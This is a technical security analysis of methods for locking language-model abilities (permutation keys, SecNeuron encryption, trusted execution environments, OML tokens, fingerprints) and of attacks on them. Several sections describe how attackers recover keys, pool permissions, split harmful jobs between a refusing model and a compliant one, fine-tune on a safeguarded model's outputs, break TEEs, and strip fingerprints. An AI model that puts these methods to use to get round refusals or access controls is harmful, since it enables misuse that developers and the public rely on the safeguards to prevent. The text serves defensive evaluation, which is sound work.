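El Feghali and colleagues attacked their lock in three ways, two of which concern the key itself. First, they gave the attacker part of the key to the model that had memorised the 400 biographies, applying random subsets of the correct swaps, 100 of each size. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

El Feghali and colleagues next looked for the moved weights by size, since private training tends to leave the neurons in S with smaller weights than their neighbours. An attacker who ranked units by weight size found those in S with an F1 score of about 54%. They told this attacker how many units to pick, so about 54% of the picks were also right, compared with roughly 5% for random picks.

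A more careful attacker might find S exactly. Private training changes only the weights in S, so anyone with copies of the model from before and after that stage can compare them to see which weights changed. A developer who releases both versions, or later updates the private ability, would reveal S.

The attacker would still have to work out which units to swap with each other. There are (2k)!/(2^k · k!) ways to divide 2k units into k pairs. For the 878 neuron swaps, that is more than 2^8,000, far too many to try.

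But an attacker need not guess keys at random, as Li and colleagues' gradient attack on LLA showed. A guided search needs some sign that it is getting closer to the correct key. In the partial-key experiment, the number of recalled facts gave almost no such sign until the key was nearly complete. The loss on private text might improve earlier, since it changes more smoothly, but El Feghali and colleagues do not report it for partial keys.

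Public text might also help an attacker search for the key. The first stage of training makes the fully keyed arrangement good at English, so an attacker could test whether correct swaps harm the model's performance on English text less than wrong ones do. Nobody seems to have tried this.

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They did not try a structured search for the permutation, analyse the model's internal activity, or combine clues from the weights with knowledge of the task. They have no cryptographic proof, and larger models may leak in ways theirs did not. Their remark that the key behaves "more like a cryptographic secret" than a soft access control therefore describes one experimental result, not a security guarantee.

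### Extracting facts and relearning skills

The third attack does not use the key. El Feghali and colleagues gave an attacker half of the 400 biographies and trained the public arrangement on them, allowing any weight to change. They then tested the model on the other half. If the lock worked like a password lock, training on some of the facts would recover the rest.

The experiment started from three models: an ordinary model, a tiered model before private training, and the same tiered model after private training, when its keyed arrangement had memorised all 400 biographies. All three soon memorised the attacker's half of the biographies, but none reproduced any facts from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data.

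Many unlearning methods do much worse than this. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), training on only 10% of the facts that a model had supposedly forgotten raised accuracy on the rest from zero to more than 60% in the worst case. A likely reason for the difference is that a password lock leaves a working route to the answer and controls when the model uses it, whereas in the public arrangement of a tiered model, some of the neurons on that route are in the wrong layers. Ordinary training changes weight values but doesn't move neurons between layers.

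The three starting points also make the test easier to interpret. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a case in which training on facts about some invented people improved multiple-choice scores on unrelated facts about others. Without a model that has never seen the facts to compare against, a tester could mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

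The test may still miss some leakage. El Feghali and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if the model produced the whole answer exactly. A model might never produce a person's salary but still assign the true figure a slightly higher probability than a false one. They also gave no two people the same profession, hobby or salary, so every such answer that the attacker's model learned from the first half was wrong for everyone in the second half. A more sensitive test would compare the probability the model assigns to the true answer with the probabilities it assigns to false answers it had not seen.

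Another reason for caution is Deeb and Roger's warning that training on some facts may fail to bring out others if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model. El Feghali and colleagues also added the biographies after the model's original training. Such facts were harder to recover in Deeb and Roger's tests, so older knowledge behind a permutation key might be easier to extract. This is less of a worry than it is for unlearning, because El Feghali and colleagues' method only locks abilities that the developer adds after the first stage of training.

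However sensitive the experiment is, it concerns facts that an attacker can get only from the file, because nobody can work out one invented person's salary from another's. But an attacker can learn Spanish from any large collection of Spanish text, without recovering anything that the developer hid. The failure to extract biographies therefore does not show that Spanish would stay locked.

El Feghali and colleagues' results show how easily someone without the key could add Spanish to a model. To check that the permutation did not disadvantage authorised users, they compared the smaller tiered model with an ordinary model of the same design. They trained both on 2 billion tokens of Spanish from a public dataset, changing the same small share of the weights, and the two became about equally good at predicting Spanish. Training the tiered model took about two and a half hours on eight graphics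 processors, and training the ordinary model should have taken no longer.

The attacker in that comparison would start from an ordinary model. El Feghali and colleagues did not report what happens when an attacker trains the public arrangement of a tiered model on Spanish. The model would probably learn Spanish, since it is capable and the attacker can change every weight. It is an open question whether it would learn faster than a model that had never contained Spanish.

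Traces of a skill can greatly reduce the training a model needs to acquire it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) found that small chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and lost it, starting from the same performance. In models trained on chemical formulas, the difference was 4 to 11 times. A tiered model's public arrangement may gain much less from the Spanish stored in S, because it never learned Spanish, whereas the models that relearned a skill had once used it in their normal arrangement.

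A developer could test whether the hidden Spanish gives an attacker a head start by repeating the biography experiment with Spanish and the same three starting models, and comparing how many tokens each needs to reach a given loss. Even if there were no head start, the attacker would still end up with a model that works in Spanish.

A permutation key is therefore more promising for confidential facts than for skills that anyone can teach. If the private data are the hospital's records and nobody else has them, training on other medical text will not reproduce them. A key protecting Spanish is worth no more than the cost of training a public model, and the same is true of following instructions, which El Feghali and colleagues taught with a public dataset. They hope eventually to restrict abilities such as advanced virology, where the lock's value would depend largely on how hard the training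 material is for an attacker to find.

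## Deployers who combine their keys or permissions

Customers of the same developer can help one another get around a lock. The software firm and the publisher might combine their Code and Story keys to reach Health, which neither has permission to use. They might also give each other access to Code and Story.

Write P₁ and P₂ for the two customers' permitted tasks. Health lies outside P₁ ∪ P₂, while Code and Story lie inside it. Attribute-based encryption and SecNeuron aim only to keep a coalition away from what lies outside the union. (A coalition may also compare its copies to find and erase fingerprints, but that helps it avoid being traced rather than gain a task.)

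### How attribute-based encryption resists collusion

In *Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption*, Sahai and Waters (2005) wanted the head of a computer science department to be able to encrypt a document for anyone who is on the faculty, in the systems group and on the hiring committee. If each person simply had a separate key for each attribute, a systems lecturer who is not on the committee could borrow the committee key from a colleague in another field and read a document meant for neither of them.

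To prevent this, Sahai and Waters used secret sharing, which splits a secret into parts that are useless until somebody has enough of them. If a rule requires two attributes, we can picture the secret as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each user gets a different random line through that point. The user's key part for attribute 1 is the line's height at x = 1, and the part for attribute 2 is its height at x = 2. Suppose the secret is 5, attribute 1 is being a hospital and attribute 2 is having a current licence.

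| User | Line | Part for attribute 1 | Part for attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed hospital | 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 |
| Hospital with a lapsed licence | 5 + 3x | 8 | None |
| Licensed publisher | 5 + 7x | None | 19 |

The licensed hospital draws a line through its two points, which crosses the axis at 5. If the other two users pool their parts, the line through 8 and 19 crosses at −3, which is wrong. If everyone had received parts of the same line, these two users would have held 7 and 9 and recovered the secret. The real scheme does this arithmetic with very large numbers and hides the heights in exponents, so users never see them. A rule that needs d attributes uses a polynomial of degree d − 1 instead of a line.

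SecNeuron attaches its access rules to the encrypted data, so it needs the later scheme by Bethencourt and colleagues, which splits the secret in the encrypted data instead of in the user's key. Encryption picks a random number s and hides the data behind α · s, where α comes from the master key. Each user's key has its own random number r. Leaving out the mathematics that conceals these numbers, decryption works as follows:

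- the main part of the key gives (α + r) · s
- the attribute parts give r · s, if they satisfy the rule
- the difference is α · s, which recovers the data

With two required attributes, the attribute parts work on two shares of s, where s = 2s₁ − s₂. A licensed hospital therefore gets the correct value, 2rs₁ − rs₂ = rs. If the lapsed hospital has the random number r and the publisher has r′, combining their parts gives 2rs₁ − r′s₂. This equals neither rs nor r′s, so they can't remove the random number from either main part.

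Bethencourt and colleagues prove this secure against attackers who use only the basic operations of the underlying mathematical group and cannot exploit how a computer represents its elements. They see this as a limitation and hope for a proof from more standard assumptions.

Other ways of encrypting data for groups may not resist collusion. *Attribute Based Encryption with Non Monotonic Access Structures* points to systems that as few as two colluding users can defeat. A developer who replaces SecNeuron's attribute-based encryption with another scheme would have to check that the new scheme resists collusion. If a model is locked with one key for all users, they have nothing to combine, but anyone who obtains that key from a legitimate user can pass as authorised, as Nagamori, Ito and colleagues acknowledge in *Access Control with Encrypted Feature Maps for Object Detection Models* (2022).

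Collusion is also harder to prevent when several organisations issue the attributes. For example, a health regulator might certify hospitals while the developer grants licences. *Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption* (Chase, 2007) gives the example of a rule that requires two of three listed attributes. Alice has one, a Rhode Island driving licence, and Bob has another, being a student at Brown University. They must not be able to satisfy the rule by combining their keys. The random number in each user's key prevents this when there is a single issuer, but with several issuers something else has to tie together the parts that each user collects.

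### SecNeuron's collusion theorem

Wang and colleagues state that SecNeuron resists collusion if its two kinds of encryption are secure and its tasks satisfy the Task Controllability Principle. Under this principle, every task must have neurons of its own, and removing them must disable the task. Their proof covers three things a coalition might try.

A coalition could try to calculate a missing AES key from the keys it already has. In the three-task example, the software firm and the publisher can together open seven of the eight neuron groups, all except "Health only". In a model with five tasks, a coalition with permission for four could hold 31 of the 32 keys. The keys it holds do not help it find the missing one, because the developer draws the random element behind each key independently.

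The coalition might instead try to combine its members' permissions to open the encrypted secret for the "Health only" group. The random numbers in the users' keys prevent this.

That protection applies within the rule for a single task. SecNeuron joins the rules for different tasks with OR, so the software firm can open the Health-and-Code group and the publisher can open the Health-and-Story group without combining their attributes. The remaining possibility in the proof is that they pool the neurons from both groups and use them for Health.

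Suppose the selector has chosen 100 neurons for task t2, and the coalition is two customers, one with permission for t1 and the other for t3.

| Neurons chosen for | Number | Can the t1 customer decrypt them? | Can the t3 customer? | Can the coalition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t2 only | 60 | No | No | No |
| t1 and t2 | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| t2 and t3 | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All three tasks | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
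| Total decrypted | | 25 | 20 | 40 |

The coalition has 40 of the 100 neurons, more than either customer has alone, and the other 60 stay encrypted. It also has the neurons that the selector assigned to no task, some of which may matter for t2 because they matter for every task.

Combining keys in this way does not break the attribute-based encryption. Its definition of collusion resistance allows a group to decrypt only what at least one member could decrypt alone, and each of the 40 neurons meets that condition. But a model's ability depends on how its neurons work together, so a model with all 40 may be able to do something that neither the model with 25 nor the model with 20 can do. Collusion resistance for each encrypted group of neurons therefore does not guarantee collusion resistance for a task.

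Wang and colleagues address this gap with the Task Controllability Principle, which assumes that removing t2's own neurons is enough to disable t2. If that holds, the coalition cannot perform t2 with the 40 neurons it has. The developer has to test the assumption by removing those 60 neurons and measuring how well the model still performs t2.

The argument also holds only if removing more neurons never improves performance. The principle only requires that removing some subset of t2's neurons from an otherwise complete model disables the task, but a coalition's model may lack many other neurons too.

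### SecNeuron's results as coalition tests

Wang and colleagues report no experiment in which several customers merge their models, but their tests of single deployers with several permissions can serve the same purpose. This is an inference from the OR rule, not a claim they make.

Let T′ be the set of tasks that share a group of neurons. A customer with permissions P can open the group if T′ and P have at least one task in common. At least one member of a coalition can therefore open it exactly when

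T′ ∩ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) ≠ ∅

A coalition can open the same groups as a single deployer with all of its members' permissions. Every customer starts from the same file, so the members can merge their models by copying each decrypted neuron into its original position. The merged model is identical to the single deployer's model, so it must get the same scores.

(With AND instead of OR, this would not hold. Opening the Code-and-Story group would require one key that satisfies both rules, and the software firm and the publisher could not join their keys to make one.)

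On Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on locked Code rose from 36.73% to 50.75% when a deployer with Math and Story permissions also had Email. A coalition of Math and Story holders would therefore gain the same amount if an Email holder joined, closing nearly a third of its accuracy gap with the full model. The coalition would not need to break a key or have permission for Code.

It is less clear how much the Email holder gains by joining, because Wang and colleagues did not test a deployer with only the Email permission. Such a deployer might score close to 50% without any help. To find out whether merging creates an ability that no member had, the developer would have to compare the merged model with the best model any member has alone.

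Adding the Email permission also raised Gemma's score on locked Health, from 21.64% to 27.76%. On OPT-6.7B, when a holder of the Story permission joined holders of Health and Math, the score on locked Code rose only from 24.76% to 25.00%. The effect of an extra member therefore depends on the model and the permission.

The table lists the largest set of other permissions that Wang and colleagues tried against each task, with the accuracy that remained.

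| Locked task | OPT-6.7B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Health | All four others: 25.66% | All four others: 28.45% |
| Email | Health, Math, Story: 28.88% | Math, Story: 29.44% |
| Code | Health, Math, Story: 25.00% | Email, Math, Story: 50.75% |
| Math | Not locked unless all tasks were | Email, Code, Story: 47.03% |
| Story | All four others: 21.93% | Not locked unless all tasks were |

Only three of the ten combinations of model and task were tested against all the other permissions together. Testing all ten would take only five runs per model, one for each task.

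Even that might miss the best result a coalition can get, because its members can leave neurons out. On OPT-6.7B, a deployer with Health and Math permissions scored 23.50% on the locked Story task, while one that also had Email and Code scored 21.93%. In the image classifier that Wang and colleagues tested, adding permission for food pictures lowered accuracy on locked transport pictures from 25.46% to 23.27%. These differences are small, but they show that decrypting more neurons does not always make a model better at a locked task. A coalition could try different subsets of its neurons and keep the best one, or start a relearning attack from the merged model.

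### Pooled permissions

Pooling is simpler than any of this because the publisher can copy the software firm's unlocked model and run it next to its own, without decrypting or merging anything. The publisher can also send its programming requests to the firm, which runs them and returns the answers.

A coalition with permission for every task can rebuild the original model. Every group of neurons is either the common group or belongs to at least one task, so some member can open it. In the three-task example, the hospital, the firm and the publisher can open all eight groups between them. Their merged model has every neuron in its original place, including those that the lock removed from their separate models. If a licence for one task cost $20,000, each member would get all three tasks for that price.

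Wang and colleagues exclude both kinds of sharing because SecNeuron is meant to stop people from using abilities without authorisation. They attribute recovery of the full model to weaknesses in the access policy.

A better access policy alone probably could not prevent such sharing. The policy determines which keys decrypt a group of neurons, but it has no effect after a qualified customer has decrypted them. The developer could refuse to sell different tasks to companies that seem likely to cooperate, such as subsidiaries of the same group, but it often would not know which companies these were. Changing OR to AND would not help, because the publisher could still copy whatever model the firm had.

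Wang and colleagues also suggest a trusted execution environment (TEE), which would prevent customers from copying or merging their unlocked models if it worked as intended. It would not stop the firm from answering the publisher's requests. These look technically like the firm's own requests, so the developer would have to rely on a contract, or on hardware that limits how much each customer can use the model.

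### Combining what the models can do

Customers can also divide a forbidden job between models without sharing any keys or weights. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies this with a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that usually complies. The capable model does the difficult parts that look harmless, and the weaker model does the easy parts that are harmful.

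In their threat model, the attacker has a set of models and works in turns. At turn n, the attacker looks at all the earlier prompts and answers, chooses a model mₙ and a prompt xₙ, and receives the output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). A test r marks each output as 1 if it is what the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1 within N turns and loses if not. When the set contains only one model, this is ordinary single-model misuse.

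The definition has to limit the attacker, because someone who could write the desired output unaided could ask any model to copy it out, and the model would have contributed nothing. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly study attacks that follow a fixed automatic procedure.

In one experiment, the aim was to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The capable model wrote a program without being told about the flaw, and the weaker model then edited it to add the flaw. Another language model, GPT-4, judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw.

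| Models | One request | In steps, using the same model | Weaker model editing Claude 3 Opus's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The middle column matters because breaking a job into steps might help even with a single model. Here it barely helped Llama and hurt the other two models, so most of the improvement came from combining models. That improvement ranged from 6 percentage points for Mixtral to 39 for Llama.

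Some jobs don't obviously divide into harmless and harmful steps. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weaker model invent three related but harmless tasks, gave them to the capable model, and showed its solutions to the weaker model as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised the success rate of Mixtral, the weaker model, from 10.8% to 21.5%.

These models are now old, and the experiments did not involve locked abilities. Claude 3 Opus could presumably have written the flawed programs but refused to, whereas SecNeuron tries to remove the ability itself. If no model in a coalition can program, splitting a programming task into steps may not help much.

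Jones and colleagues point out that attackers could combine models specialised for particular applications, and a task-by-task lock produces something close to such a model. A deployer with the Math permission could use its locked model to work out an algorithm in ordinary mathematical language, then use a small public model to turn it into a program. Neither the encryption nor the threshold δ would prevent this, because δ limits only what the locked model can do by itself.

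None of these studies tested such an attack on a locked model. A good test would follow the design of the experiment above, measuring the public model on a single request, the public model working in steps, and the two models together. The difference between the results for the two models together and those for the public model alone would show how much the locked model contributes to a task it is supposed to be unable to do.

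*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures how much a strong hosted model helps an attacker who also has weaker models. Dividing up the job worked better than leading methods of tricking the strong model with prompts. A monitor that looked for patterns across many separate conversations reduced the misuse, but the attack still often got past it. Groups of accounts can spread the requests for parts of a job more widely. A developer whose customers run the model on their own machines sees none of their conversations.

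*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes attacks that train an open model on a stronger model's answers to harmless-looking questions in a scientific field. The attacker aims to transfer enough knowledge for the open model to carry out harmful tasks in that field. Jones and colleagues' attacker needs the stronger model for every new job, but this attacker can stop using it after training.

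Customers of a locked model could train on one another's outputs in the same way. The software firm might use its Code permission to generate thousands of programs and give them to the hospital as training data. The hospital could then relearn Code from these programs without the firm revealing a key or a neuron. This is still a form of pooling, because the firm has permission for Code. A coalition with no permission for Code might also make progress towards it by training on answers from a related task, such as Math, though how much would depend on what the two tasks have in common.

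A coalition can share knowledge about a model as well as its abilities. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of colluding attackers in machine learning, defines collusion as coordination in which the results of one attack improve another. One attacker might corrupt the training data so that a partner can later extract private information more easily, or two users of a finished model might exchange what they have learned about it. The survey's list of attacks does not include pooling keys or permissions, so a lock could resist collusion in SecNeuron's sense and still be vulnerable to collusion in the survey's sense.

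This matters for SecNeuron's promise to protect training data. In one of Duddu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker tried to identify which images had been used to train a classifier. Working alone, the attacker found 1.5% of them at a fixed low rate of false alarms. This rose to 3.5% when images that a partner had reconstructed from the classifier replaced half of the attacker's own data, but was only 2.1% when they replaced three quarters. Wang and colleagues tested their data protection only against a deployer with the Story permission and no partner. A deployer with the Email permission could extract some of the Enron messages from its own model and share them with the Story deployer, who would then have a better starting point for finding the rest.

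## Deployers who keep, share or leak what they have decrypted

The hospital can keep using Health after its licence ends, without breaking any encryption, by saving the neurons that its key has unlocked. The saved copy is an ordinary model file, which the hospital can also give away.

This undermines one of the uses that Wang and colleagues propose for SecNeuron. They imagine a smart device with a built-in language model. When somebody switches the device to "child mode", an exchange of keys disables tasks such as social content, and nobody has to download the model again.

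Exchanging keys works well for adding a task, since the device can't decrypt the new neurons until the new key arrives. It doesn't work for removing one, because the old key still opens the old file. For a model with five tasks, a deployer could have saved any of the following before the switch:

| What the deployer saved | Size | After the switch to child mode |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute-based private key | 694 bytes | Recovers the AES keys and then the neurons |
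| The AES keys themselves | At most 512 bytes (32 keys of 16 bytes) | Decrypt the neurons directly |
| The unlocked model | Up to 6.4 GB for OPT-6.7B | Runs without any key |

The developer could re-encrypt the model under new keys and send out a new file, but the deployer can ignore it and keep using the old one. Re-encryption therefore protects only later versions of the model. This still gives the developer some leverage, because a hospital that stops paying no longer gets improvements.

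Child mode can still work if whoever controls the device wants the restriction. A parent has no reason to save the old key, and the child may have no way to get it. But an ordinary software switch would then work almost as well, and Wang and colleagues designed SecNeuron because a hostile deployer can remove such switches. A hospital whose licence has lapsed, unlike the parent, benefits from keeping the key it should delete.

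Wang and colleagues do consider a related risk, that a deployer might assemble the complete model from a series of permissions. Their remedy is to keep the keys and the unlocked neurons inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### What a TEE adds

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes three protections that a trusted execution environment (TEE) offers. The hardware encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never holds, and it is meant to prevent tampering with that memory. It also provides attestation, a signed measurement of the loaded software that lets someone elsewhere check what is running. According to the same paper, Nvidia's version extends this protection to graphics processors, so a model's weights stay protected there and on the link to the main processor.

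With SecNeuron, the pieces could fit together like this:

1. The hospital downloads the encrypted model and starts the developer's program inside a TEE.
2. The hardware measures the program and signs a report, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The developer's server checks the report and the hospital's licence.
4. The server sends the private key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
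5. The program decrypts the permitted neurons there and answers the hospital's prompts.

Wang and colleagues report no tests of this combination. If it worked as intended, the hospital would never see the keys or the unlocked weights, so it could not keep them or retrain the model. The developer could also make the program shut down unless its permission was renewed every day, and then withdraw Health by withholding renewal.

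A TEE would not stop a software firm from using its Code licence to write malware, or from training another model on the answers it receives. Wang and colleagues note that TEEs protect the confidentiality and integrity of a model's parameters but "cannot prevent abuses".

The developer's program also has to be sound. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the TEE in AMD's server processors, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the program has a bug that writes weights to a log file, the TEE won't prevent the leak.

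Step 4 has its own weakness. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), found that an attacker can divert some attested connections, so that the sender checks a genuine machine but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer who relied on such a connection could check a genuine TEE but send the key to a compromised machine.

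### When the attacker owns the machine

AMD designed its trusted execution environment (TEE) on the assumption that whoever physically hosts the machine will not tamper with the hardware. A company that rents computers from a large cloud provider may accept this. But a hospital that runs a locked model on its own premises is the host, and the developer is using the TEE because it doesn't trust the hospital.

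Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that such tampering can be done with second-hand equipment worth less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory to monitor the traffic, and extracted a key that an Intel processor uses for attestation. The key let them sign false reports, so they could run graphics-processor workloads with no TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation checks.

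The device can read only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can learn to recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and the earlier Battering RAM attack, and explains that fixing it would require changing the processor hardware.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another physical attack, which uses a small device to make a server silently lose some of what it writes to memory. Server TEEs encrypt memory without checking that it is current, so the processor then reads old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, the attack also allowed the researchers to forge attestation reports. The device takes minutes to install.

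Some attacks do not require opening the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's TEE that lets the program managing the virtual machines read and change protected memory or forge attestation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, a second attack that exposes data in AMD's protected virtual machines. A hospital that runs its own server also controls the program that manages its virtual machines.

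Putting the weights on a protected graphics processor doesn't avoid the problem. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's system, explains that the protected virtual machine on the main processor holds the sensitive data first and has full power to configure the graphics processor. Anyone who compromises that virtual machine has effectively undermined the graphics processor's protection too.

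The manufacturers regard the physical attacks as outside what their products promise. AMD replied to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for this reason. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. In a notice about two previous attacks, Intel (2025) recommended a stronger memory-protection mode against one type of attack and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

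Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The introduction to AMD's TEE instead concludes that the attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical tampering. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a rented machine in a guarded building, but Schneier's objection is hard to answer when a locked model runs on a customer's own server. If a Code licence costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, $1,000 of equipment is a small obstacle, though the work also takes skill.

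A developer could release keys only to machines in known, guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues report that organisations using TEEs have begun to check machines' locations, and that some are approving individual processors. The hospital could then rent a protected machine from a cloud provider and still keep its patients' records from the developer. But the model would no longer run on the hospital's own premises, and the developer would have to trust the provider not to help the hospital.

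### Shielding part of the model

Before graphics processors had TEEs, a developer who wanted to protect a large model had to use the main processor's TEE, which is much slower at the multiplications that language models need. In many designs, the TEE therefore disguises the weights and gives them to an ordinary graphics processor, which does the heavy multiplication. The TEE then converts the result into what the original weights would have produced.

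The disguise must take little computation to undo, or the TEE would save no time, and this limits how well it can hide the weights. Suppose a design reorders the columns of a weight matrix and multiplies each by a secret number. Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, and reordering leaves every column intact. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, an attacker can look for columns in the public model that point in nearly the same directions. An attack called ArrowMatch breaks designs based on reordering and scaling by comparing the disguised columns with those of a public model.

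A later design, ArrowCloak, counters this by adding a shared secret vector that changes the columns' directions. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak as well, by exploiting structure that the shared vector leaves. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the common disguises in one algebraic framework, derives a systematic attack on the whole family and proposes two additions that close the gaps the attack exploits.

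Other designs also hide the data sent to the graphics processor by adding noise and later subtracting its effect. They can compute that effect in advance to save time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in this approach. An attacker can cancel out reused noise, just as they can cancel out a reused keystream in counter mode. None of these attacks requires breaking into the TEE, so better hardware would not fix these designs. Running the whole model in protected processors makes the disguises unnecessary, but leaves the developer exposed to the attacks on TEEs.

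### Leaving a small part with the owner

A developer could also withhold something that every request needs. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for models that anyone may download. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, and a "loyal" model gives good answers only with the owner's permission.

Let x be a prompt and M the original model. The user computes h(x), a short value tied to the prompt, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key k to return a permission token:

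p = σ(h(x), k)

The user then runs the downloaded model on both x and p. The output should be close to M(x) with the right token and noticeably worse without it. The owner does only the small calculation that produces the token, and the user's machine does the rest.

The owner could then withdraw permission simply by no longer issuing tokens. A hospital that had saved the file and all its old tokens could repeat old prompts but not use new ones.

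Task limits are harder to enforce. Cheng and colleagues suggest that h could be a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the prompt without revealing it. This protects patients' privacy, but the owner can't tell from h whether the hospital is asking for a diagnosis or a program. The owner could still count the hospital's requests and cut off its access, but it would need further proof of what each prompt contains to allow Health requests and refuse Code requests.

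The greater difficulty is building a model that cannot work without the token. Cheng and colleagues begin with a program that checks a digital signature and runs M only if the signature is valid. An attacker with white-box access can delete the check, so it has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would destroy what the model has learned.

They prove three results about how far this is possible:

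- No scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers.
- A secure scheme exists if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model. This is a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.
- If an attacker collects N authorised answers, and N is at least C · (d + log(1/η))/ε², it can learn to imitate the model with average squared error at most ε and probability at least 1 − η. Here d measures the complexity of the class of models it searches, and C is a constant.

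Cheng and colleagues use the third result to argue for limiting the number of authorised answers. But the result shows that a certain number of answers is enough for an attack, not that fewer would be safe. An attacker who starts from a good public model may need far fewer. Their definition of successful theft is also narrow, since it requires the copy to match the original within the small error allowed to authorised users and so excludes slightly worse copies that could still be well worth stealing.

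*OML* (Cheng, 2025), a set of slides on the proposal, compares ways to build it. Ordinary software obfuscation only makes the check harder to find. Running the model under homomorphic encryption makes it about 1,000 times slower. A TEE requires suitable hardware and trust in the manufacturer. Nvidia now sells graphics processors with TEEs, although the slides say none are commercially available.

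OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, drops the requirement for permission in advance. Instead, it fingerprints each copy so that the owner can detect unauthorised use later, an approach they call "next-day security". They acknowledge that the owner cannot revoke access once a host has the model, and that private use goes undetected. OML 1.0 therefore doesn't solve the problem of the hospital's lapsed licence, but it may help when a publisher leaks its copy to somebody who offers it as a public service.

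### Tracing a copy

If the developer suspects that an online service is running a stolen copy, it can send the service the secret fingerprint prompts and count how many get the expected response. The developer does not need to see the service's weights.

The developer needs many fingerprints because using one as evidence may reveal it, and every host can then filter it out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without significantly reducing its performance on standard tests. Earlier methods either managed a few hundred at most before performance suffered or used strings of random words that a host could easily block.

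Their prompts are natural English sentences of 16 tokens. To choose a response, they rank the possible next tokens by likelihood, skip the top ones, which together have 80% of the probability, and pick randomly from the next three. The response is unusual but already plausible, so training the model to give it disturbs the rest of the model less than training it to give a random word.

The random choice also protects innocent hosts. A model without the fingerprints gives the chosen response with probability at most 1/3, if the developer keeps its random choices secret. Suppose the developer tests 100 fingerprints and accuses a host only if more than 60 match. An innocent model should match no more than about 33, and the probability of a false accusation is at most

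exp(−(2/100) · (60 − 100/3)²) ≈ 0.0000007

Most fingerprints also survive some further training. After Nasery and colleagues trained a model with 8,192 fingerprints to follow instructions, it still gave more than 60% of the secret responses.

SecNeuron's single file makes leaks difficult to trace, however, because two customers with the same permissions unlock identical models. If one of them leaks its key or its model, the developer cannot tell which. To trace leaks, the developer would have to fingerprint and encrypt a separate file for each customer. It still wouldn't have to repeat this when permissions changed, but it would lose the convenience of a single file. None of these studies tested whether fingerprints survive when SecNeuron removes the neurons a customer can't decrypt.

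### Coalitions that compare copies

If every fingerprint belongs to only one copy, two customers can find the fingerprints by giving their copies the same prompts and comparing the answers. Any prompt on which the copies disagree may be a secret fingerprint prompt. Nasery and colleagues consider coalitions that give the most common answer among their copies, give the least common answer, or refuse to answer unless all the copies agree.

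They defend against this by letting copies share fingerprints. The developer creates M fingerprints and assigns each one to each copy independently with probability p. To investigate a service, the developer sends it all M fingerprint prompts. For each secret response that comes back, the developer adds one point to every copy that holds the matching fingerprint. The developer then accuses the copy with the most points.

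Nasery and colleagues tested this with 2,048 copies, M = 2,048 and p = 0.243, so each copy held about 500 fingerprints. The table shows what a coalition of three would do, assuming that copies without a fingerprint all give the same ordinary answer.

| Colluders holding the fingerprint | Expected number | Most common answer | Least common answer | Unanimous only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 888 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
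| One | 856 | Ordinary | Secret | Refusal |
| Two | 275 | Secret | Ordinary | Refusal |
| All three | 29 | Secret | Secret | Secret |

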